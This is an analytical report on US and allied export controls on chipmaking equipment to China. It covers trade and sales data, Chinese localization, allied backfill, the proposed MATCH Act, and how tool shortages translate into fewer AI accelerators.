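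Chinese customs data show much lower sales by American firms than the companies' own revenue figures do. China recorded only about $2 billion of chipmaking equipment arriving directly from the United States in 2025, down more than 34% from 2024 and the lowest since 2017. Most of the gap exists because American firms now ship many of their tools from factories abroad. Applied and KLA make tools in Singapore, and Lam's largest factory is in Malaysia. Company revenue also includes service, and the fiscal years differ.

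Allen tracked this change by dividing the three firms' equipment sales in China, excluding services, by American exports of such equipment to China. The ratio was 1.1 in 2016, 1.5 in 2020 and 3.1 in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that much of the early change came from companies legally avoiding controls that applied only to goods shipped from the United States. American export figures alone would therefore suggest that the American position in China had collapsed, even though the companies' business there was steady.

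Foreign toolmakers depended on China even more in early 2024. Reinsch and colleagues report that Chinese buyers provided 45% of the major Western toolmakers' revenue in the first quarter, almost double the share a year earlier. Much of this was stockpiling. In July 2024, the chief executives of ASML and ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition tools, told investors that Chinese customers would probably buy less soon because they were struggling to "digest" their earlier purchases. Allen takes this as confirmation that many tools had not yet been installed. A Lam executive described similar "inventory stocking" the following month.

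Sales growth outside China is unlikely to explain the whole fall since then. If a firm's sales to China held steady, its sales to the rest of the world would have to grow by about 90% for China's share of its revenue to drop from 45% to 30%. The whole market grew by 15% in 2025. Chinese purchases from these firms must therefore have fallen from their peak, as expected after customers had stockpiled equipment.

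Japanese companies' sales in China declined later. TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026) reports that the combined Chinese sales of Japan's five leading toolmakers fell 10% in the year to March 2026, their first fall on record. The report links the fall to China's growing use of its own tools. Chinese fabs may also have been drawing on machines they had bought early, and Japan's export controls may have blocked some sales. The total doesn't separate the effects of these possible causes.

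### What overcrowding does to the figures

Among China's leading toolmakers, AMEC had more than five times as much revenue in 2025 as in 2020, and Piotech, which makes deposition tools, had about 13 times as much. Li (2026) reports in *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* that Chinese suppliers have record orders stretching into 2027, although component shortages could delay delivery.

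Chinese toolmakers' profits have grown less reliably, because dozens of firms sell similar machines. According to Tom's Hardware, Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, blames local vendors for undercutting each other to win share in fabs that American, Japanese and Dutch firms used to supply. Hsiao found that the two largest profit increases among listed Chinese toolmakers in the first half of 2026 depended heavily on items unrelated to equipment sales.

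Price cuts make Chinese toolmakers' gains look smaller in revenue than in machines sold. If a toolmaker sells 30% more machines at prices 20% lower, its revenue rises by only 4%. If the world market grew by 15% over the same period, the toolmaker would lose share by value even while putting many more machines into Chinese fabs. Market shares measured in dollars can therefore understate how much a buyer has reduced its dependence on foreign tools.

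The low prices may not last. Yicai Global reports that the Chinese industry association's secretary-general and other insiders expect a shake-out, and CSET suggests that mergers could strengthen a few national champions, including Naura and AMEC. Fewer and larger firms could spread research costs over more sales and offer better service. Most of the failing firms' customers would probably go to other Chinese suppliers, so China's total share need not fall with the number of toolmakers. But duplicated work on easier tools has used money and engineers that could have gone into lithography or inspection, where China is furthest behind.

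### The dispute over design-out

Reinsch and colleagues argued in November 2024 that American controls were making Chinese fabs drop American toolmakers faster. They said that chipmakers that fear losing parts and service avoid American machines even where they can still buy them legally, so American firms lose those sales and the US government loses leverage over the next generation of fabs.

Their evidence includes the high localization rates for 2023 and the growth of Chinese toolmakers. Revenue at the ten largest rose 39% in the first half of 2023. Naura's revenue grew about 50% that year, and AMEC's grew 32%. Companies told CSIS that officials were directing Chinese fabs to buy most of their equipment from a "white list" of domestic suppliers, even where the tools gave worse results. An investor in the memory maker YMTC told the Financial Times that the company used Chinese equipment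 where it could, then equipment from countries other than the United States, and developed tools with suppliers if neither was suitable.

The argument extends to niches with very few sellers. Reinsch and colleagues name one American and one Israeli firm as the dominant suppliers of wafer-level packaging inspection, and say that a control on either company can significantly affect global shares. This is arithmetically possible, but the companies' published sales don't show that it has happened.

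CSIS disclosed that two American toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, funded the study. Both would benefit from looser controls, and much of the evidence on lost orders came from interviews with companies in the industry. American sales to China were still rising at the time, but toolmakers told the researchers that sales would have grown much faster without design-out. That may be true, but it is hard for outsiders to check.

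Allen reached a different view in a study that CSIS also published in late 2024 and that Reinsch had reviewed in draft. Allen stresses that China was trying to replace foreign tools before the controls began. A 2015 roadmap for Made in China 2025, the government's industrial plan, called for Chinese firms to supply half the equipment for 90- to 32-nanometre production before 2020 and 30% of the equipment for 20- to 14-nanometre production before 2025. It also called for a domestic EUV scanner before 2030. State funding for the plan included $1.3 billion for Naura in 2021.

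Allen also collected figures on research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers. Their spending had grown very quickly since 2015, but growth slowed somewhat after 2021. If the 2022 controls had set off a boom, growth should have accelerated. He suggests two reasons why it didn't. The new rules cut Chinese toolmakers off from American components and expertise, and Chinese fabs may have spent so much stockpiling foreign machines that they temporarily wanted fewer domestic ones.

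If the stockpiling explanation is right, customers made some purchases in 2023 and 2024 that they would otherwise have made later. Strong American sales in those two years therefore can't prove that the controls were harmless, and weak sales in 2025 and 2026 can't prove design-out.

Allen's best comparison is with solar cells. The United States put no controls on the equipment for making them, and China came to dominate both the cells and the equipment anyway. So China could have replaced at least the simpler foreign chipmaking tools even if there had been no controls. The comparison doesn't show how fast China would have done so. Solar equipment is less complex than chipmaking equipment, and a fab that could rely on Lam and Applied would have had less reason to put up with a poor domestic machine.

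YMTC's history supports parts of both arguments. In 2019, before any significant American control applied to YMTC, the company and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people to removing American technology from its production. Restrictions on YMTC therefore can't have caused this effort. But in April 2018 the United States had cut off sales of American chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, and Chinese companies concluded that they could be next. Allen accepts that such fears increased Chinese demand for local tools, but he doubts that demand alone could make the tools work.

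CSIS's later article on localization comes closer to Reinsch's view. It notes that the state had supported toolmakers since 2014, but domestic firms still held only about 10% to 15% of the Chinese market before the allied controls tightened, because few customers wanted their tools. The controls gave customers a reason to try them. On this account, subsidies paid for the machines and controls helped create demand for them, so the increase in domestic firms' share would have been smaller if either had been missing.

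Government orders to buy domestic tools also make it harder to attribute localization to the controls. Van Gerven (2026), in *China’s chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*, cites reports that Beijing now requires chipmakers to source at least half of their new production equipment domestically. Such a rule would raise localization whether or not Chinese fabs feared American controls, but Beijing's fear of further controls may be one reason for the rule.

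### What trade data can show

A causal study has to estimate what trade would have looked like without the controls. Bonnet and colleagues, economists at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, did so using monthly data on exports from the United States, the European Union and five Asian economies between January 2017 and August 2024. The data covered 32 categories of goods in the chip supply chain, including 17 categories of equipment, five of which were affected by the American controls.

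Their method makes three comparisons at once. It starts with the change in exports of restricted types of tool to China after a control. It then uses exports of the same tools to other countries to remove changes in worldwide demand, and exports of unrestricted goods to China to remove changes that affected all Chinese purchases. In terms of growth rates, the effect is roughly

(restricted goods to China − restricted goods elsewhere) − (unrestricted goods to China − unrestricted goods elsewhere)

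The AI boom should have little effect on this calculation if it raised demand for a given tool by a similar percentage everywhere. Exports of restricted and unrestricted goods followed similar trends before each control, which makes the comparison more credible.

| Exporter | Estimated effect on exports of restricted equipment to China |
|---|---|
| European Union | +139% |
| Singapore | +94% |
| Japan | +65% |
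| South Korea, Malaysia | no statistically significant effect |
| Taiwan | −38% |
| All six together | +66% |
| United States | no statistically significant effect |

The estimate for the six together amounts to about $11.45 billion a year more than the earlier average. The October 2022 controls account for a rise of 28%, and the late 2023 controls for 74%. Bonnet and colleagues think the second effect was larger partly because Chinese fabs expected the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales too. Taiwan's decline probably reflects its close ties with American chip companies.

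The central estimate for American exports of restricted equipment is a 19% rise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 5% fall to a 49% rise. Without a large fall in American exports, the other countries' gains are weaker evidence that they replaced American tools than they first appear. The United States did lose share of China's imports, because other countries' exports grew faster.

Part of the European increase can't have replaced American sales, because the Dutch company ASML has no American competitor in scanners. Bonnet and colleagues mention that Chinese customers ordered more of the DUV models they could still get. These orders were probably for stockpiling or for new fabs. The trade categories are too broad to separate scanners from the etch and deposition tools in which European and American firms do compete.

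Singapore's increase is also hard to interpret because trade statistics, unlike market shares, record where a machine comes from, regardless of who owns the factory. If Applied or KLA ships a tool from its Singapore factory instead of from California, Singapore appears to replace the United States in the trade data, even though the same firm made the sale. American companies' Singapore factories probably account for some of the 94%.

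The method also can't remove the effect of a surge in Chinese demand for the specific tools the controls covered. Stockpiling would produce such a surge, and so would a subsidy programme aimed at the same bottlenecks. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changes in each country's demand for broader groups of products, the estimate for the six exporters fell from 66% to about 37%. It remained statistically significant, so part of the effect was specific to the restricted tools, but much of the original estimate may have come from demand that would have existed without the controls.

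A later version, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain*, again finds higher equipment exports from the European Union, Japan and Singapore. It concludes that unilateral controls may redirect supply chains instead of constraining them. The trade data suggest that China kept its overall access to foreign chipmaking equipment, but they can't show whether it got the particular machines it needed for advanced chips.

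Crosignani and colleagues may have underestimated the gains at foreign suppliers of listed Chinese companies because their sample, as Reinsch and colleagues note, included some foreign firms subject to American rules. Controls can also reduce allies' sales. Bonnet and colleagues cite research by Ando, Hayakawa and Kimura, who found that Japan's exports of high-end chips to China fell after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List. The effect may differ for chipmaking tools, or for controls on a whole country rather than one customer.

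### Telling the causes apart

Each of the main explanations predicts a somewhat different pattern.

| Cause | Expected pattern | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Chinese fabs replace restricted American tools with other suppliers' | Rivals' exports of restricted types rose, but American exports did not clearly fall |
| Subsidies and orders to buy Chinese | Chinese firms gain before the controls as well as after, mostly in easier tools | They grew quickly from 2015 and gained most in planarization, etch and deposition |
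| Stockpiling | Foreign sales to China surge ahead of expected rules and then drop | China's share of Western toolmakers' revenue reached 45% in early 2024 and later fell |
| AI investment outside China | Chinese firms lose world share in fast-growing segments even while their sales rise | They lost share in test and packaging in 2025 |

The AI boom's effect is the easiest to separate from the other causes, because an analyst can compare Chinese firms' share within China with their share of the world market. But the boom also affects the Chinese market by making foreign tools scarce. Lee cites this shortage, along with American controls, as a reason more Chinese companies are looking for domestic machines. The boom can therefore lower Chinese firms' share of the world market while raising China's localization rate.

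Over time, it should become easier to distinguish stockpiling from a change of suppliers. If Chinese fabs only bought early, their foreign purchases should recover once they have installed the stored machines and need new ones. If they have switched suppliers, their purchases from American and Japanese firms will stay low even as they expand. The fall in Japanese sales covers only one year, which is too short to show which has happened.

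The effects of controls and subsidies are much harder to separate. The American and Chinese governments concentrated on the same advanced tools, and China increased its support partly in response to American policy. Comparing segments doesn't separate the effects either, because the tools under the strictest controls are also the hardest to make. China's share in lithography may be tiny because the controls on scanners worked, or because Chinese firms would have struggled to build scanners under any rules.

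Analysts could answer some of these questions with data on sales by firm, tool type and customer country, and on when fabs installed the machines. They could at least see whether a Chinese fab that stopped buying an etch tool from Lam bought one from AMEC or Tokyo Electron, or had bought enough machines the year before. But TechInsights' shares don't include the location of each sale, and customs records don't identify the seller.

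## How rivals in other countries fill the gap, and how governments try to stop them

When American rules stop Lam from selling an etch tool to a Chinese fab, the fab can turn to Tokyo Electron. If Japan allows the sale and the tool passes qualification, the Japanese company gets the order plus years of parts and service. This substitution, called backfill, gives every allied government a reason to delay its own controls, because companies in the last country to restrict sales pick up the orders that companies elsewhere have lost. Since 2019 the United States has tried to prevent backfill by persuading allies to adopt similar controls and by applying American law to machines made abroad.

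### From one Dutch licence to a set of allied rules

The effort began with one EUV scanner, which the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell to a Chinese customer in 2018. The customer was widely reported to be SMIC. American officials pressed the Dutch to stop the sale. The government didn't renew the licence when it expired in mid-2019, and ASML never shipped the scanner. The Dutch could block the sale without a new law because EUV scanners already required an export licence.

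In December 2020 the United States put SMIC on the Entity List, but BIS presumed denial only for tools "uniquely required" to make chips of 10 nanometres or below, and judged other applications case by case. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party obtained some of the licensing results for an investigation published in October 2025. One toolmaker had applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates, of which BIS approved 110 and denied 22. Another had applied for 66, of which BIS approved 39 and denied five. The rest were pending or had gone back to the companies without a decision. The approved tools were probably for less advanced chips, but the listing did not cut off SMIC's supply of tools.

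The broader controls followed from October 2022, and each left something for Chinese fabs to buy.

| Date | Measure | What Chinese fabs could still buy |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2019 | The Netherlands lets ASML's EUV licence lapse | All DUV scanners |
| December 2020 | The US lists SMIC | Many American tools under licence; Dutch and Japanese tools |
| October 2022 | The US controls tools, end uses and services for advanced chips | Most Dutch and Japanese tools |
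| July 2023 | Japan requires licences for 23 types of tool | Types not on the Japanese list |
| September 2023 | The Netherlands requires licences for newer immersion scanners | Older immersion scanners |
| October 2023 | The US extends its rules to older immersion scanners bound for advanced fabs | The same scanners, for other fabs |
| December 2024 | The US widens its reach over foreign-made tools and lists 140 more names | Many tools from 33 exempt countries |

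In September 2025, BIS extended Entity List restrictions to any company in which listed firms own at least a half share. It suspended the rule in November 2025 for a planned one-year period, as part of a trade truce with China.

The American rules therefore work in two layers. More than three dozen types of tool that are useful only for advanced chips need a licence for export to anywhere in China. Other tools need a licence only if the buyer is on a restricted list or makes advanced chips. The Netherlands and Japan have country-wide controls much like the American ones, but their restrictions on particular buyers are narrower. The two layers leave a gap for "node-agnostic" tools, which work equally well on advanced and simple chips. A Chinese fab that isn't restricted can buy these tools freely, and it may then pass them to a restricted fab or start making more advanced chips itself.

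### How many governments have to act

The EUV case worked with one government because only one company sells the machine. Immersion scanners and etch tools are harder to control.

| Tool | Main foreign sellers | Governments that have to act | What remains for Chinese fabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | ASML | Netherlands | Nothing |
| Immersion scanners | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands, Japan | Older ASML models; Chinese machines in trials |
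| Dry etch tools | Lam, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan and countries where these firms have factories | Tools outside the controls; AMEC and Naura |

Chinese chipmakers have mostly replaced restricted immersion scanners with older ASML models. The Dutch restrictions covered the NXT:2000i and newer models. Chinese orders for two of these, the 2050i and 2100i, fell to zero between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. China's share of the immersion scanners ASML sold rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. The 1980i can make 7-nanometre chips, although more slowly and with more waste. Most of the fabs that bought it described themselves as makers of simpler chips, so the rules for advanced fabs didn't apply to them.

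A control can therefore fail even in a near-monopoly if it covers only the newest model. To close this gap, the Netherlands would have to restrict machines that many Chinese fabs use to make ordinary chips, which would cost ASML much more. Japan would have to do the same, since Nikon could otherwise take some of the orders.

The United States and Japan together could cut off most of the supply of dry etch tools, but neither could do it alone. Allies can only make it harder for Chinese toolmakers to get parts, since no allied agreement can stop those toolmakers from selling at home.

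### What each rule catches and misses

The furthest-reaching American instrument is the foreign direct product rule, which extends American law to certain foreign goods that depend on American technology. In 2020, BIS used it to stop foreign chipmakers that depended on American tools from supplying Huawei. In December 2024, BIS applied the same approach to chipmaking tools.

For a deposition tool built in South Korea, BIS checks whether the rule covers that type of tool and whether it depends on American technology, as almost any modern machine does because it contains chips. If both are true, the seller needs an American licence to ship the tool from South Korea to China, because South Korea isn't exempt. If the seller built an identical tool in Japan, which is exempt, and shipped it from there, the sale would be subject to Japanese law instead.

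The 33 exempt countries include Japan and the Netherlands, whose firms matter most for backfill. As part of a bargain for the exemption, both governments introduced their own controls, which don't fully match the American ones. The rule for foreign-made tools also covers fewer types of tool than the rules for tools made in the United States. Without the exemption, BIS could in theory restrict almost every machine from Tokyo Electron and ASML, but it would need their cooperation, or the threat of cutting off American parts, to make the rule work.

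American parts can also bring a foreign tool under American law. For most goods going to China, BIS claims authority if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of the value. In October 2023 it lowered this threshold to zero for some older immersion scanners bound for advanced Chinese fabs. A foreign toolmaker can stay under the 25% threshold by replacing some of its controlled American parts, which gives it a reason to design out American suppliers. To avoid the zero threshold, it would have to replace all of those parts.

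Under the rule on US persons, an American engineer needs a licence even to repair a Japanese tool in a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips. When the rule took effect in October 2022, ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. But a Dutch, Japanese or Chinese engineer can often do the same work. A year later, BIS also exempted Americans employed by companies from many allied countries, so the rule now restricts American toolmakers much more than their foreign rivals.

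Servicing is a large business for those rivals. ASML has a repair centre in Beijing, which it was reportedly upgrading in 2025. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that ASML had applied for American licences to send items to two Chinese fabs, SwaySure and SiEn, and to its own Chinese repair subsidiaries. BIS had approved none of the applications the committee saw, but that didn't stop ASML from serving those fabs from the Netherlands.

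Controls on components target Chinese toolmakers that fill the gap, which the other measures hardly affect. A Chinese etch tool still needs parts such as electrostatic chucks, which hold the wafer in place, and generators that power the reactive gas. American firms already need licences to send many parts to Chinese companies that build advanced tools. The controls don't cover equivalent parts from other countries, and general-purpose parts such as valves are hard to trace because many industries use them. The best targets are components with very few makers. ASML told investors in its 2024 annual report that it would effectively cease to do business if it lost its optics from Zeiss for long, and Chinese scanner makers have no supplier of comparable quality.

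An ally has authority over its companies' factories, engineers and paperwork, so its own export controls can cover all of them at once. Its officials also know the firms better than the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does. But allies decide when to act and how much to restrict. By late 2025, none had matched the American restrictions, which cover all tools and services supplied to listed Chinese buyers.

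### American tools from Southeast Asia

Statistics on how much foreign rivals have replaced American toolmakers in China can mislead, because the American firms also supply China from factories abroad, such as those in Singapore and Malaysia. The three big American firms' combined revenue in China was still $19 billion in 2025, although direct shipments from the United States fell by 34%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

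American export law used to depend heavily on where a company built a tool. A machine shipped from California was subject to every American export rule, but one from Penang with few American parts could fall outside most of them, even when the same company sold it. The December 2024 rule narrowed this gap. It doesn't exempt Malaysia or Singapore, so Lam now needs a licence to ship a covered type of tool to China from either California or Penang.

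This leaves plenty of legal trade. An unrestricted Chinese fab, for example, can still buy a node-agnostic American tool from Singapore without a licence. The $19 billion is therefore a poor measure of evasion, and the fall in direct shipments doesn't reliably show how well the controls have worked. The committee's figures for 2024 suggest that American firms avoid selling to restricted buyers, wherever they build their machines.

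### What the five toolmakers' records show

The House Select Committee on the CCP asked Applied Materials, ASML, KLA, Lam and Tokyo Electron for their sales to each Chinese customer in fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. All five cooperated. The committee assumed the data was accurate and didn't investigate whether any sale had broken the law.

Chinese customers spent $38 billion on the five firms' products and services in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. This spending made up 39% of the firms' worldwide revenue. State-owned enterprises accounted for 69% of the Chinese total. Five restricted companies, including SMIC and YMTC, were among the top 30 Chinese customers of each toolmaker.

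The evidence on backfill comes from sales to buyers that were already restricted when the sale took place.

| Seller | Sales to restricted Chinese buyers, 2024 | Change since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials, KLA and Lam together | $786 million | −56% |
| Tokyo Electron | $1.23 billion | Combined with ASML, more than tripled |
| ASML | $2.98 billion | Combined with Tokyo Electron, more than tripled |

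These sales made up 1.5% of the three American firms' worldwide revenue and 9% of the other two firms'. The committee concludes that American controls have created an uneven market in which foreign toolmakers can sell where American ones can't. The figures support that, but they don't show that foreign firms took over $4 billion of American orders. The American firms' annual sales to these buyers fell 56% to $786 million, a loss of about $1 billion. ASML and Tokyo Electron gained at least $2.8 billion, nearly three times as much.

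Much of the foreign gain must have other causes. ASML sells mainly scanners, which no American company makes, so it could hardly have replaced the American etch and deposition tools. The group of restricted buyers also grew when the United States listed YMTC in December 2022. ASML's sales to YMTC then counted as sales to a restricted buyer, even if YMTC bought no more than before. Tokyo Electron is the better test because it competes directly with Lam and Applied Materials. Its $1.23 billion is roughly as large as the American loss, but some of it did not replace American sales, since the company was already selling to these customers.

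"Restricted" also has a wide meaning in the report. It covers companies on the Entity List, on a Treasury list that bars certain investments, or on a Pentagon list of companies with military ties, along with their known affiliates. Only the Entity List directly controls exports, so an American firm didn't need a licence for every sale in the table.

The records also suggest that new Chinese buyers replaced restricted ones as Lam's customers. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to already restricted Chinese companies fell by about $900 million. Its sales to companies that were on a U.S. list by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion, mostly because of buyers that hadn't yet been listed when they bought. The committee suspects that some of these buyers were substitutes for the restricted fabs. SwaySure and its sister company PST, which the United States listed in December 2024,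 belong to the same Shenzhen state investor as an older Huawei-linked fab. If the new buyers were substitutes, listing one fab moved Lam's tools to another in the same network. But a building boom among newer companies might also explain the sales, and it would look the same in the data.

Sales by ASML and Tokyo Electron to restricted buyers appeared to fall in early 2025 but stayed above 2022 levels. A few months of orders can't show whether the companies had become more cautious or their customers had bought enough.

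The most important of the committee's nine recommendations was to replace controls on particular buyers with country-wide controls on all tools that can process standard 300-millimetre wafers and on every other chokepoint tool. It said the government should first seek agreement with the Netherlands and Japan, and use the foreign direct product rule if they refuse. The committee also proposed controls on components, location tracking for tools that China may still buy, and more money for BIS. It also proposed that any fab in the world that uses American or allied tools be barred from using Chinese ones.

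The committee answered the objection that this would ruin the toolmakers by quoting their own executives. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said that if China were shut out, "The fabs would be built somewhere else." KLA's chief executive made a similar point. That may hold for chips the world needs anyway, but some Chinese fabs exist because the state wants domestic production, and nobody would build those elsewhere.

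### What the MATCH Act would require

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would turn much of this programme into law. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced it in April 2026 with members of both parties, and senators introduced a companion bill. The original version gave allies 150 days to match American controls. It banned sales to any Chinese buyer of immersion scanners and cryogenic etch tools, which cut deep holes at very low temperatures. It also named five companies whose plants allies would have to stop supplying: SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei. Tom's Hardware reports that within two weeks the sponsors dropped the cryogenic etch ban and softened the rules on servicing.

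A later version, which Baumgartner (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the House defence bill in June, works as follows:

1. Within 90 days of enactment, the Commerce and State Departments identify chokepoint tools and components, and the Chinese plants that make advanced chips. A tool counts as a chokepoint if no country of concern makes a comparable one in high volume. Some tools count automatically, including older immersion scanners.
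2. American diplomats ask allied governments to restrict these tools for all of China. The allies must also presume denial for any export to the identified plants and require licences for servicing there.
3. After 240 days, the departments certify that the allies have complied or tell Congress which have not. The Commerce Secretary can extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days.
4. If an ally hasn't complied, the United States applies the controls to that country's tools itself. It can remove the ally's exemption from the foreign direct product rule or restrict what the ally's toolmakers may do with essential American components.
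5. If the ally later adopts matching controls, the United States can lift its own. It must restore them if the ally's enforcement weakens.

The threat over components is serious for ASML, which makes light sources in San Diego. The June version also sets the threshold for American content at zero and covers any tool containing a chip that depends on American technology. "Servicing" includes remote software updates, training and advice as well as repairs. Existing foreign-owned factories in China are exempt, which protects Samsung's and SK hynix's plants. The section expires after five years.

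If the president signed a bill with the June terms in mid-December 2026, allies would have until about mid-August 2027, or mid-October with the extension. The final terms could differ.

On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. It contains the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips, according to a Swedish news article, Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) ("Proposed American defence bill contains three laws on chip exports to China"). The bill was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then needed final votes in both chambers, which Bloomberg expected within days. The MATCH Act was therefore close to adoption on 9 December but not yet law. A day earlier, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) had reported that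 Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the act was too broad and might be delayed until 2027.

The act has Senate sponsors from both parties, including the Republicans Pete Ricketts and Jim Risch and the Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favours a hard line on China, endorsed the act because it closes the gap between American and allied controls. American toolmakers have mixed interests because the act would restrict Tokyo Electron along with Lam, but American firms could also lose Chinese sales that they can still make legally.

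The Dutch government is the most active opponent of the MATCH Act. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China. Sjoerdsma flew to Washington on 9 December to argue against the act. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary given existing agreements, according to China Money Network's *Dutch Minister Heads to Washington to Challenge China Chip Restrictions* (2026). The European Commission also says that allies should agree on controls through consultation. Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

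### Would it speed up Chinese substitutes?

ASML's main argument against tighter controls, apart from its own losses, is that they would push China to build its own scanners. Wennink said in January 2023 that Chinese companies that couldn't buy the machines would eventually develop them, and that more pressure would make them try harder.

The House Select Committee on the CCP replies that China is already trying as hard as it can. In 2015, long before the allied controls, the Chinese government's roadmap called for a domestic immersion scanner by 2025. The committee also suspects that Chinese toolmakers already have about as much state money as they can usefully spend. SiCarrier, for example, raised $2.8 billion by selling a quarter of one subsidiary.

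This answers only part of ASML's objection. A ban may add little to the state's ambition, but it would give Chinese scanner makers customers and production experience. As long as SMIC can get a reliable NXT:1980i, it has little reason to risk production on an untested domestic machine. Catching up in lithography could still take many years, so a ban might reduce China's supply of scanners well before Chinese firms could make a good substitute.

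The MATCH Act also aims to slow the Chinese substitutes. The June version treats every Chinese toolmaker as a restricted plant, so allied suppliers would presumably have to stop sending parts to companies like SiCarrier. Its review of chokepoints includes optics, lasers and DUV light sources. If Germany and Japan enforced such controls, Chinese scanner makers would lose suppliers while gaining customers.

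The deadlines create a more immediate problem because Chinese fabs would have eight months or more to buy scanners before any allied control had to take effect. According to the June text, an extension could lead to more stockpiling. ASML sold 279 DUV systems worldwide in 2025, so a rush of orders could add considerably to the number already in China. Those machines can run for many years if someone maintains them, so ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* treats the restriction on servicing as critical. The December text still pressures allies to stop servicing tools at Chinese fabs, according to Techkoll. For the first few years, that could affect Chinese output more than the ban on new sales.

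## How a missing tool becomes missing computing power

When a fab is refused a tool, the effect reaches AI developers only after several steps. The fab processes fewer wafers, or fewer of its chips work. The packaging plant then finishes fewer accelerators, and data centres install less computing power for training or running AI models. The loss can shrink or disappear if another input, such as memory, was already in shorter supply.

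### From wafers to accelerators

The number of accelerators a country can make in a month is

wafers × chips per wafer × fabrication yield ÷ chips per accelerator × packaging yield

Fabrication yield is the fraction of processor chips that work, and packaging yield is the fraction of assembled packages that work. The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits the number of usable accelerators, because an accelerator designed for HBM is useless without it.

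In a hypothetical example, a fab processes 10,000 wafers a month with 60 chips on each, and half the chips work. That gives 300,000 good chips, enough for 150,000 accelerators with two chips each. At a packaging yield of 90%, the plant ships 135,000 accelerators. If it loses its supplier of inspection tools and misses more bad connections, packaging yield might fall to 70% and output to 105,000.

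Now suppose there is only enough HBM for 100,000 accelerators a month. The plant ships 100,000 at either yield, so poorer inspection doesn't reduce its output. This holds only if the plant finds the faulty packages before it attaches the memory, because otherwise it has to scrap good memory along with them.

| Memory supply | Output at 90% packaging yield | Output at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 135,000 | 105,000 |
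| Enough for 100,000, faults found before memory is attached | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Enough for 100,000, faulty packages waste their memory | 90,000 | 70,000 |

The memory cap can also prevent a loss of wafers from reducing output. If there is only enough HBM for 100,000 accelerators and faults are found early, the fab could lose a quarter of its wafers and still produce the same number of accelerators.

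Fabrication yield falls sharply as chips get larger, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect that ruins it. Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks trends in AI, calculates that if 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone processors work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre chips would work at the same defect density. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, shrank the processor chips in its Ascend accelerators from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the newer 950. At that defect density, the change would raise yield from about 18% to 35%.

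Analysts estimate total computing power by multiplying the number of accelerators by the performance of each. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, as the unit. Huawei's Ascend 950 does about half as much arithmetic per second as an H100, so a million of them count as roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents. This comparison uses rated peak speeds, but Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so users probably get less out of each Ascend chip than the comparison suggests.

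### Why the effect comes late

The tools already in factories, called the installed base, keep running after a government bans new sales, so a ban stops a fab from growing but doesn't make it shrink.

Many Chinese fabs also stockpiled tools. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a 2025 SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, describes how Chinese firms rush to order years' worth of Japanese and Dutch equipment before allied governments match each new American rule. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected to be added to the Entity List, though it wasn't. A fab can install stored machines when it has the space and staff, so China's chip output can rise for years while its tool imports fall.

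Production adds a further delay. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC's wafers take about eight months to become packaged Ascend processors, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware. If a critical machine broke down today, wafers that had already been through it would keep coming out as accelerators for months.

### Older scanners, used several times per layer

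A DUV scanner can't print the finest features of an AI chip in one exposure. A fab can instead split a layer's pattern into two, three or four coarser patterns and print them one after another, a method called multiple patterning. SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips made this way in 2022, without any EUV machines.

The method takes more scanner time, and every extra exposure has to line up with the earlier ones. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, estimates that Chinese fabs need one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. It cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's and has yields as low as 20%. If the fab in the example spent twice the scanner time on each wafer and its yield fell from 50% to 20%, its output would drop from 135,000 accelerators a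 month to 27,000.

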